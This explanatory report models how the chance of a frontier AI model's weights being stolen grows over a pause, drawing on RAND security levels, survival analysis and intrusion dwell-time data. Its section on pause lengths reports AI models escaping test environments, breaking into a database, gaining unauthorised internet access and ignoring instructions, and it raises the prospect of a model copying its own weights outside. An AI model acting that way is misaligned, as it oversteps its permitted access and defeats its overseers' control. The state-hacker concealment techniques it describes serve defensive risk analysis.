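# How the risk of AI model weight theft grows with the length of a pause

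## Model weights, pauses and the attackers who would steal a held model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model has billions of them. Together with the architecture (the plan by which the numbers connect), they make up the model, so anyone who copies the file that holds the weights and has the computers can run it. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of that file. Any company that sells access to a model has to worry about theft, but the problem changes when a developer trains a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best of its time, and then decides not to release it. Someone has to guard the file for as long as the pause lasts, and attackers can keep trying to steal it throughout.

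A hold is the period during which a developer keeps and protects a trained model without releasing it. Holds usually result from a wider pause, which can be unilateral, where one developer or country stops while its rivals continue, or coordinated, where the leading developers or countries stop together. The type of pause affects how long a held model is worth stealing. In a unilateral pause, rivals may soon build something as good, whereas in a coordinated pause the held model could remain among the best in the world for years.

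### Why a copied file is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard account of the problem, draws on the American research organisation's interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its argument is largely about cost. To train a frontier model from scratch, a rival needs data, know-how and huge amounts of computing power; reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is a much smaller secret that more people know, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

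On those figures, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. This is a rough estimate using 2024 prices, but the gap between training and running costs is so wide that the exact prices hardly matter. A thief also needs hardware to run the model, so a lone hacker with one laptop would gain little from terabytes of weights, while a state or a large company with its own data centres would gain nearly all of their value.

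The thief also escapes supervision. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this to someone running a stolen copy. Theft of a held model can be worse than theft of a released one, because the developer may have judged the held model's safeguards not yet good enough for release.

The theft of model weights cannot be undone. Unlike a stolen password, which a company can change, stolen weights keep working on any suitable computers, even offline, and the thief can pass copies to anyone. Deleting the original does not disable those copies. The developer could normally train a better model and hope that the stolen one goes out of date, but during a pause it has agreed not to do so.

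The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Files this large are easier to monitor and harder to smuggle out than the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

### The public record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, identified no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". A Meta language model leaked in March 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. These leaks show how little an owner can do afterwards, but they are not evidence that a spy or criminal broke into a developer's servers.

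Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for the measures they take against such attempts. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. The Reuters journalist Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her story on the letters, that few cases of stolen weights are known. The companies did not immediately answer her questions, and none of the five appears to have published a reply to Khanna since.

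In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI with five headline findings. The third is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction here means training a model on another model's answers, which doesn't require access to the other model's weights. None of the five headline findings mentions stolen weights.

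The lack of publicly known thefts is some comfort, since a stolen frontier model in wide use would be hard to hide for ever. But the House report has a classified annex, and a theft of weights by a foreign state is the sort of thing that would go into one. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record is almost as consistent with one or two undisclosed thefts by a state as with none, and it is far too thin to yield a monthly rate of theft.

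### How long pauses last

The pauses that developers have carried out are short. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. On 18 August, OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at that date, though OpenAI wrote elsewhere that the pause had not halted all research.

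A month later OpenAI paused again. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company suspended training of its most capable models while it repaired its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. This second pause also covered internal inference, the running of frontier models inside the company. It lasted 11 days by OpenAI's own count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an August 2026 post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports a somewhat longer pause of several weeks in the company's riskier reinforcement learning environments.

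These were pauses in training, so they provide little evidence of how long anyone can guard a finished model. GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer example of a held model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A developer that shelves a release still has a trained, capable model on its servers, with no customers, and may have to guard it indefinitely.

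Proposed pauses and slowdowns would last far longer than anything tried so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing the whole field in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and wrote of an "extra year or two". Some proposed international treaties would halt the most advanced AI development for many years. A halt of ten years, to take an illustrative figure, would be more than 300 times as long as OpenAI's September pause.

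Developers use unreleased models in their own research, so a held model is not simply locked away in storage. According to Transformer, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model that had ignored instructions and posted its results publicly, then improved the safeguards and resumed using it internally. The article also raises the possibility that a malicious employee could get such a model to send its own weights to a foreign government, or that an escaped model could copy itself to an outside server.

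RAND assumes in its analysis that a commercial model must be available online around the clock, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. A held model has no paying customers, so its developer could in principle cut it off from every network, though each internal use would undo some of that isolation.

### Five grades of attacker and five of defence

RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attackers whose operational capacity has the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions used in the table.

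| Attacker | Typical examples | People | Duration | Budget | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
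| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

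The OC3 row covers both crime syndicates and insiders, who are people who have or have had authorised access to the weights or to the systems that hold them. An insider usually has far less than the ten professionals and million dollars given in that row, but RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same.

This scale already includes the duration of an operation, which makes it useful for thinking about pauses. If an attacker starts from nothing on the first day of a hold, eleven days are enough for an OC1 operation but too few for an OC2 one. A year is enough for a full OC4 operation, while a full OC5 operation needs a hold of several years.

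RAND's figures describe the scale of effort an operation is comparable to, not how long a theft would take after a pause begins. An intelligence service in OC5, RAND's most capable category of attacker, would not start from nothing on the first day. It would bring infrastructure and access built up over decades, and may have been inside the developer's network before the model existed. A short pause therefore does not rule out theft by the strongest attackers. A long pause also gives attackers who were not ready at the start time to prepare.

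RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The Washington Post reported that American spy agencies conducted 231 cyber operations in 2011, so the order of magnitude is plausible, although nobody outside the agencies knows how many of those would count as OC4. States must divide this capacity among all their targets, but a frontier model that its developer considers too dangerous to release would presumably be a high priority.

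The required defences increase quickly with each security level (SL). At SL2, a developer follows good industry practice throughout, keeps the weights only on servers and monitors the copies. At SL3, it allows access only through software interfaces that make copying hard, and authorises fewer people. At SL4, it isolates the storage, adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and uses four independent layers of security. At SL5, it uses eight layers, keeps the weights on a completely isolated network and supervises everyone who comes near them.

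RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would protect trained models but would have limited connectivity and fixed software. Those restrictions would be a much bigger problem for a commercial service than for a model that nobody outside the company is using.

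A developer cannot adopt only some of these measures, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Even if one server is well guarded, an attacker can steal a less secure copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

RAND's experts agreed much less about the upper half of the scale than the table suggests. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the levels that matter most for a long hold, because the threat there comes mostly from OC4 and OC5 attackers.

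The definitions of the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* don't put a number on "likely" or specify a period of time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, points out that "likely" could be defined as a probability. The period matters because a system that would likely stop an OC4 operation might face one of them in a two-week hold and dozens in a ten-year one. RAND also scores how feasible each method of attack is, but those scores apply to a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely.

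## How a monthly theft risk adds up over a pause

A small monthly chance of theft can grow into a large one over a pause that lasts years. If attackers have a 1% chance of stealing the weights each month, they have about a 45% chance of stealing them within five years. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with risks that build up this way. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and engineers use it to study how long machine parts last. Here, it applies to how long the developer remains the only one with the weights.

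No one appears to have published an estimate of the chance of theft by length of pause, or even of the monthly rate for a single frontier model. The monthly theft rates below are therefore illustrative, and the percentages are calculated from them.

### From a monthly chance to a cumulative one

The hazard rate is the chance of theft in the next short period, given that no theft has happened yet. Survival is the chance that nobody has stolen the weights by a given date. The cumulative theft probability is one minus survival.

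Suppose the chance of theft is p in every month. The weights survive one month with probability 1 − p, two months with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n months with probability (1 − p)^n. The cumulative theft probability after n months is then:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a monthly risk of 1%, the chance of at least one theft is 11% after one year, 30% after three, 45% after five and 70% after ten. Multiplying 1% by the number of months would give 120% after ten years, which is impossible. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026), a paper on how a company can turn public scores for software flaws into its own risk figures, similarly warns that a 90% chance over 30 days can't be scaled up to a year by multiplication. For short pauses, multiplication gives nearly the right answer. A two-week pause at 1% a month carries a risk of about half a percent by either method.

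Attackers don't work in monthly rounds, and the hazard can change from one day to the next, so survival analysis also has a continuous form. Write h(t) for the hazard at time t. In each short interval, survival shrinks by h(t) times its current value. *Attributing Hacks* (2016), which applies the method to hacked websites, points out that the resulting equation is the one for nuclear decay. Its solution gives the cumulative theft probability by time t:

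1 − exp(−∫h(u)du), with the integral running from 0 to t

The integral is the area under the hazard curve. If the monthly hazard h is constant, the formula for the probability of theft within t months becomes 1 − exp(−ht). A monthly theft probability p corresponds to a hazard of h = −ln(1 − p). When p is 0.01, h is almost the same, at 0.01005.

The cumulative probability of theft by the end of a pause depends only on the area under the hazard curve. A hazard of 2% a month for six months followed by 0.5% a month for thirty months gives a cumulative probability of 24% after three years. Thirty months at 0.5% followed by six at 2% gives the same total, although a successful thief would then tend to get the weights later and have less time to use them.

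A constant hazard also gives the hold a half-life, the time it takes for the chance of no theft to fall to 50%. At 1% a month, the half-life is 69 months, a little under six years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which uses the constant-hazard model for a different purpose, notes that survival falls to 80% in about a third of the time it takes to fall to 50%. At 1% a month, a developer prepared to accept a 20% chance of theft could wait 22 months, and one that would accept only 10% could wait ten months. To stay under 10% for five years, the monthly rate would have to be below 0.18%.

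The hazard from a single software flaw is not constant. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to 1,362 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and found that the hazard falls with age, as attackers move on to newer flaws and defenders install fixes. Towards the steep end of their plausible range, the hazard on day 90 is about a tenth of that on day 1. New flaws keep appearing, though, so the total hazard need not fall over a pause of several years. Researchers and vendors published more than 48,000 new flaws in 2025, and an international forum of security teams raised its median forecast for 2026 to 65,632. An isolated store running a small, fixed set of software would be exposed to fewer new flaws.

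### Adding up the routes

The weights are safe only if every route to them fails, including software flaws, bribed employees and tampered hardware. If the routes are independent, meaning that success by one doesn't change the odds of success by another, their survival probabilities multiply and their hazards add. Suppose outside hacking contributes 0.5% a month, insiders 0.3% and suppliers 0.2%. The total is 1% a month, and the five-year risk is again 45%. Closing the supplier route completely would lower that risk to 38%, while closing the hacking route completely would lower it to 26%.

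The hazards of separate copies of the weights add up in the same way. Shaffer and Voicu observe that many machines with a low hazard each can contribute more to the total than a few machines with a high hazard each. A developer with low-risk copies on hundreds of servers may therefore face a greater total risk of theft than one with a single higher-risk copy.

Independence is a strong assumption. In Shaffer and Voicu's example, fifteen flaws each have a 2% chance of being exploited, which gives a combined chance of 26% if they are independent. If all fifteen are in the same piece of web software, the combined chance may be close to 2%, and the 26% figure would overstate the risk about thirteenfold. A single administrator's password could also open several routes to the weights, so counting each route separately would exaggerate the risk. Leaving out a route would understate it. Shaffer and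 Voicu's model covers only catalogued flaws and omits phishing, misconfigured systems and the supply chain, each of which they suggest adding as a further hazard.

### When nobody knows the rate

Suppose the monthly theft rate is uncertain because a developer's security is equally likely to be good, with a rate of 0.2%, or weak, with a rate of 5%. The correct method is to calculate the chance of no theft over the whole pause separately for good and weak security, then average the two results. Putting the average rate of 2.6% into the formula instead gives the right risk for the first month but overstates it for longer pauses.

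| Length of hold | Constant 1% a month | Constant 2.6% a month | Equally likely to be 0.2% or 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 year | 11% | 27% | 24% |
| 3 years | 30% | 61% | 46% |
| 5 years | 45% | 79% | 53% |
| 10 years | 70% | 96% | 61% |

The curve for the uncertain case flattens because the weakly guarded models tend to be stolen early. Suppose there are 1,000 models, half with good security and half with weak. After a year, 488 of the well-guarded models have not been stolen, compared with 270 of the others. After three years, 465 and 79 remain. Most of the remaining models are well guarded, so the average monthly theft risk among them is 0.9%, down from 2.6% at the start.

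*A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces this result to work by Proschan in 1963. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes the case of two constant rates, where the combined rate keeps falling toward the lower of the two. In the example, it would approach 0.2%.

The same arithmetic shows how a single developer's estimate of its own security changes over time. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that its security is weak. That probability falls to 36% after one year without a theft and to 14% after three years. The developer has more reason to think its security is strong, but the security itself has not changed. If it is weak, the model still has a 5% chance of being stolen each month.

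Waiting to see whether a model is stolen is a risky way to find out whether its security is weak. The table's 61% at ten years comes mostly from the 50% chance that security was weak from the start, since a weakly guarded model almost never goes that long without being stolen. Discovering the weakness before the pause begins would be much better, for example by hiring a team to attempt a theft. Shaffer and Voicu show how to update an estimate of a defence's effectiveness after each blocked or successful test attack. They also warn that automated tests cover only known techniques, so the results are an upper bound on how well the defence would work.

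The flattening also depends on both hazards being constant. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) models a mixture of one constant hazard and one that rises with time, and proves that the combined hazard falls at first and eventually rises. Espionage operations that need years to prepare could produce that pattern. A developer would then see the risk appear to fall for several years just before theft became most likely.

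Years without a detected theft are weaker evidence of good security if the developer could miss thefts. If it would notice only half of them, three years with none detected reduce the chance of weak security to 37% instead of 14%, and there is a 30% chance that somebody already has the weights. If it would notice none, those years provide no information, and the chance of a past theft stays at 46%.

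### What zero confirmed thefts can show

The same difficulty affects the industry's record of zero confirmed thefts in the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Such a zero can be turned into an upper limit with the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event has not occurred in n observations, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from zero to 3/n. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n observations is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n and is lower still at higher rates.

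If five developers have each guarded a frontier model for three years without a known theft, they have 180 model-months between them, and the upper limit on the monthly risk of theft is 3/180, or 1.7%. Over a three-year hold, that limit corresponds to a 45% chance of theft, so the record can't rule out a risk that high even if no theft went undetected. To bring the limit down to 0.1% a month, the same five developers would need to go fifty years without a theft.

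*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical trials, gives a formula that also works at confidence levels other than 95%. At 50% confidence, the upper limit on theft risk for those 180 model-months is 0.4% a month, or 13% over three years. This may be a fairer estimate if the record is complete and past models resemble a future model held during a pause, but neither seems safe to assume.

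*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before treating a count of zero as reassuring. Methods for detecting weight theft are hard to trust because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Shaffer and Voicu note that when a company judges its defences by its own logs, a system that stops the 70% of attacks it can detect and misses the other 30% will appear to stop nearly everything. If only one theft in five became known, the upper limit from the 180 model-months would rise fivefold, to 8.3% a month, and if none did, there would be no upper limit.

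The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* gives some reason to worry that a theft could go unnoticed. According to five people familiar with the matter, staff had argued that controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. The claim concerned secrets in general, not weights, and OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Still, a company with such gaps would find it hard to be sure that nobody had ever copied a model. Full answers to Ro Khanna's letters would help to count the attempts that companies noticed, but not the ones they missed.

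Past models were also less attractive to steal. Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. For much of the period covered by the clean record, a rival could therefore get a comparable model for free by waiting. A long coordinated pause would remove that option, making theft more tempting to the strongest attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls defence against them one of the hardest problems in AI security.

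The Cox proportional hazards model, a survival analysis method that *Attributing Hacks* discusses, can represent this difference because each feature of a target multiplies a baseline hazard. If a held model attracted five times the effort and the hazard rose in proportion, the upper limit would again rise from 1.7% to 8.3%. Better defences would lower the hazard. One person told The Indian Express that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure. Nobody has measured either multiplier. The clean record is evidence against frequent, visible theft of earlier models, but it has little bearing on a covert attempt by a state to steal a model that its rivals have agreed not to surpass.

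### The risk that pausing adds

All the percentages so far are for total risk. The decision whether to pause should depend on the added risk, which is the chance of theft with the pause minus the chance without it. A model in service is also exposed to theft, often on many more servers.

If a model in service has a 1% chance of being stolen each month, the chance of theft over three years is 30%. A pause that isolated the model and reduced the monthly risk to 0.6% would lower the three-year risk to 19%. If the pause instead attracted more attackers or security teams grew careless, and the monthly risk rose to 1.3%, the three-year risk would be 38%. Most of that 38% would not be due to the pause, because the model would have faced a 30% risk if it had stayed in service.

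A pause can lower the monthly risk of theft but still raise the total risk, because it delays the model's replacement. Without a pause, the developer might replace its model after a year with one so much better that a theft of the old one would hardly matter. At a monthly risk of 1%, the chance of theft during that year is 11%. With the pause, the model has to stay safe for three years, and even at a monthly risk of 0.6%, the chance of theft is 19%.

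The successor can be stolen too. For someone mainly worried that a thief will obtain some frontier model, the relevant total includes the risk to each new model in turn. At 1% a month, that comes to 30% over the three years without a pause, compared with 19% with one, so the pause helps. Someone worried about this particular model, perhaps because it has an unusually dangerous capability, may conclude that the pause increases the risk. Much of the disagreement about whether pausing makes theft more likely could arise because some people mean theft of any frontier model and others mean theft of a particular one.

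A developer that extends a pause one month at a time can overlook the total risk. Bengio and colleagues make this point about releases of open-weight models, each of which may add an acceptable amount of risk while the total becomes substantial. If the risk of theft is a constant 1% a month, the thirty-sixth extension carries no more risk for the month ahead than the first did. But a developer that approved all 36 would have accepted a 30% chance of theft, possibly without ever discussing that number.

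The risk also depends on when the pause starts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, argues for requiring approval before training begins, partly to protect against theft. If a pause starts at that stage, the new model has no weights to steal, so its monthly theft risk is zero until someone trains it.

### Thieves who plan

The serious objection to treating theft as a random event, like radioactive decay, is that attackers adapt when they fail. An intelligence agency that fails with a phishing email may try a bribe next. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) argues that security research seldom takes account of attackers' skills, goals and capabilities, though work on risk in other fields often does. It recommends modelling how attackers learn at each stage and allowing for collusion with insiders.

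Some researchers don't treat an attack as a random event. *Assessing the risk of advanced persistent threats* (2017) deals with long, well-resourced intrusions and defines an organisation's risk as the greatest expected loss across all the strategies open to the attacker. A similarly cautious developer, unsure whether its monthly hazard was 0.2% or 5%, would use 5% rather than the average, which gives a 46% chance of theft after one year and 84% after three. This is a sensible way to choose defences but too gloomy as a forecast, since real agencies have limited staff and many other targets.

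Some of the simpler calculations also go wrong if the attacker adapts. In the earlier example, closing the hacking route halved the total hazard, but the attacker may spend the money it saves on recruiting insiders, which would raise the insider hazard. A longer pause can itself raise the hazard, because a government has reason to spend more on stealing a model it expects to remain the best in the world for ten years than one it expects to lead for six months. A monthly rate estimated during a brief pause may therefore be too low for a long one.

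A hazard rate can be useful even though attackers plan their thefts, if it's understood as a judgement made with limited information. Insurers put a price on burglary even though burglars plan too. A hazard of 1% a month means that, given everything the developer knows today, it should put the chance of theft in the next month at one in a hundred. The attacker may already have fixed the date, but the developer doesn't know it. The developer should change its estimate as soon as it learns something relevant, such as the discovery of an intruder.

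Some evidence suggests that the method can cope with deliberate attacks. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (2016) let the hazard for websites jump up and down over time, which worked significantly better than the classic Cox model. The jumps can help investigators identify hacking campaigns, which are deliberate. But that study had data on a large number of websites, while a developer has data on only one held model and perhaps no thefts.

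Because data is lacking, security researchers have tried to estimate the time to a successful attack from the time its parts take. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) treats this time-to-compromise as a random variable, whose distribution gives the chance that an attacker has succeeded by a given date. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, describes an influential version from 2006, the compromise graph, which divides an attack into five kinds of step: reconnaissance, breaching the perimeter, penetration, gaining higher privileges and doing damage. Analysts estimate how long each step takes based on known flaws and the attacker's skill, then add up the steps along the quickest path. They repeat the calculation with a new firewall or stronger passwords to see how much longer the attack would take.

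A later model by Leversage and Byres estimates an average time for each of three skill levels. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) credits the model with accounting for time and gives two reasons why time matters: attackers are less likely to pursue a target that demands more resources, and a longer gap between break-in and theft gives defenders more chance to catch them. A defence that only slows an attacker down can therefore also lower the chance that the attacker ever succeeds.

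These models are better at comparing defences than at predicting dates. *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that analysts can get most of one such model's inputs, but not the attacker's skill, from public scores for software flaws. Skill is probably the most important input for a frontier AI model held during a pause, and the most skilled attackers are state agencies that keep their abilities secret.

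## How long intruders stay hidden, and what they can take in that time

Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before being detected. Outsiders can often work it out, even though they can't measure the skill of a state's hackers. Security firms have published dwell times from real break-ins for at least ten years. These figures are probably the best evidence available on how the risk to a held model changes with time, although most of the thefts involved much smaller files than a frontier model's weights.

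### Dwell time and time to theft

The time to theft runs from the intruder's entry until the stolen data has left the network, and it can be far shorter than the dwell time. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes an intrusion by hackers working for the Chinese state. On 11 April 2024 they used an organisation's web server to reach a machine that checks logins, and copied its database of accounts and passwords. The next day they copied a second such database from deeper in the network. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after they copied the first database.

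Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, also breaks into clients' networks at their request to test them. According to Google Cloud, its test teams take five to seven days on average to reach their objective. Real intruders in 2023 went undetected for a median of 10 days, so a typical test team would finish before a typical victim noticed a break-in.

A frontier model's weights are far larger than a password database, so exfiltrating them (moving them out of the developer's systems) could take much longer. The developer might therefore catch the thief partway through, depending on how quickly it finds intruders and how much data can leave each day unnoticed.

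### Two weeks for most intruders, four months for spies

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of Mandiant investigations into break-ins during 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

The overall figure is low partly because many criminals want their victims to notice. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, ends its dwell time when it sends the demand. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attacker informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases and 14% of all cases. The victim's organisation detected the intrusion first in 52% of all cases, and an outside party alerted the victim in the other 34%.

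A spy who has copied a model has no reason to reveal it, so the developer would have to learn of the theft from its own staff or from an outside tip, which tends to come later. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 25 days when an outsider alerted the victim, and about nine days when the victim found the intruder itself.

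The median time that intruders stayed hidden was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, and has since fallen to 14. Google Cloud names ransomware as one of the factors behind the fall, so it doesn't measure how much faster defenders now find spies. The 2025 median for espionage alone is not far below the 2015 median for all intruders.

Some spies stay much longer than 122 days. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) investigated intrusions that they attribute to hackers with suspected links to China. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will, and its users stayed undetected for 393 days on average. That is slightly longer than the year RAND's scale gives for an OC4 operation, the standard kind run by leading state agencies. A few very long cases could have raised the 393-day average, so it isn't directly comparable with the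 espionage median. If the chance of detection were the same every day, an average of 393 days would mean a median of about 272.

The hackers stayed hidden so long partly because they put BRICKSTORM on network appliances and on servers that manage virtual machines, which usually can't run standard detection software. Technology companies were among the victims. In several cases the hackers logged in to internal code stores with legitimate passwords and downloaded entire repositories. In others they targeted the mailboxes of developers and system administrators. A spy could use the same methods to learn where an AI company keeps its weights and who has access to them.

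Intrusions this long also outlast the logs that record who did what on a network. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. If a company with 90-day logs finds an intruder on day 393, it has no record of the first 303 days. Even if it finds the intruder on day 122, it has no record of the first 32 days, and in the CISA case the hackers took the passwords in the first two. Some intruders also delete logs to hide what they took.

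A developer that discovered a year-old intrusion during a pause might not be able to tell whether it still had the only copy of the weights, because its logs might not go back far enough. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, but a year of logs would not reach back to the start of the average BRICKSTORM intrusion. Storing logs costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so a developer could keep all of them from the start of training until the pause ends, with copies where an intruder can't delete them.

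### Why dwell-time figures understate the problem

Dwell-time statistics include only detected intrusions, so they omit spies who are still hidden or who left without a trace. Yoder and colleagues describe several cases in which BRICKSTORM was gone from the compromised systems and investigators found it only in old backups. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported Google's warning that companies may keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years.

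Leaving out intruders who are never found can make the median dwell time look much shorter than it is. Suppose 100 spies each break into a different company. Sixty are eventually found, after a median of 122 days, and forty never are. The published median would be 122 days, but the median for all 100 is the time it takes to find fifty of them. That would be about 315 days if the sixty all had the same constant chance of being found each day. The forty undetected cases are an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one.

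Median and average dwell times can also understate how long an intruder who is in a network on a particular day will stay in total. Suppose a company suffers ten intrusions over several years, never two at once. Nine last 10 days each and one lasts 400 days, so the median is 10 days and the average is 49. The long intrusion accounts for 400 of the 490 days when an intruder is inside. On a day picked at random from those 490, there's an 82% chance that the intruder present is the one who stays 400 days. Averaged over all 490 days, the intruder present has a total stay of 328 days, with about half of it still to come.

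Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. It matters because a pause starts on a particular day, and any intruder in the network on that day is likely to be one who stays hidden for a long time. The 14-day median is close to useless for estimating how long that intruder will stay hidden, and even 122 days is probably too short.

### Intruders who stay for years

Some intruders have stayed hidden for as long as a multi-year pause might last, which makes such a pause riskier. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory that American agencies issued with allied governments, reports signs that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The group's victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

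Volt Typhoon rarely used malware after breaking in. Its hackers logged in with valid passwords and used tools already on the victim's machines, so they looked like ordinary administrators. In some cases they may have avoided logging in outside working hours. They also came back for fresh passwords. At one organisation they probably copied the login database from three servers over four years, so routine password changes wouldn't have kept them out for long.

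Volt Typhoon seems to have stolen very little apart from passwords. The agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, and that its behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. The case therefore shows that a state can keep access for as long as a multi-year pause, but it is weaker evidence of how a spy would act at a frontier developer. A spy who wanted the weights and could reach them would have little reason to wait five years. Some of the victims were also small organisations with limited security, and intruders should find it harder to stay hidden at a frontier developer.

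Volt Typhoon has continued to improve its concealment since the advisory. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at the network company Lumen discovered Volt Typhoon had been hiding its most sensitive intrusions behind a set of relays that it changed constantly.

Another group with links to China, Velvet Ant, stayed in one organisation's internal network for nearly a decade. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* (2026) describes how the group replaced the software that checks logins with altered versions, some of which recorded the username and password of everyone who logged in. The group also added its own access keys, which would have kept working after the organisation changed every password. The account comes from one security firm,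 Sygnia, and concerns one unnamed victim, so it deserves less weight than the official advisories. Still, a developer with an intruder like this could change every password on the first day of a hold and not remove the intruder.

### An intruder already inside on day one

The cumulative probability of theft should start above zero on the first day of a pause, because an intruder may have entered the network before or during training and may already have copied the weights. A calculation that uses only a monthly rate starts at zero and leaves out this earlier risk.

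The chance of starting a pause with a spy inside depends on how often spies get in and how long they stay. Suppose, for illustration, that one gets into a developer's network every five years on average. If each stays 393 days, a pause that starts on an arbitrary date has roughly a 20% chance of starting with a spy inside. If each stays 122 days, the chance is about 7%. A spy in the office network may still have to do much more to reach the weights, particularly if the developer stores them separately.

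A theft before the pause raises the starting point of the curve. Write s for the chance that someone copied the weights before the pause began, and p for the monthly chance of theft afterwards. The cumulative probability after n months is then:

s + (1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

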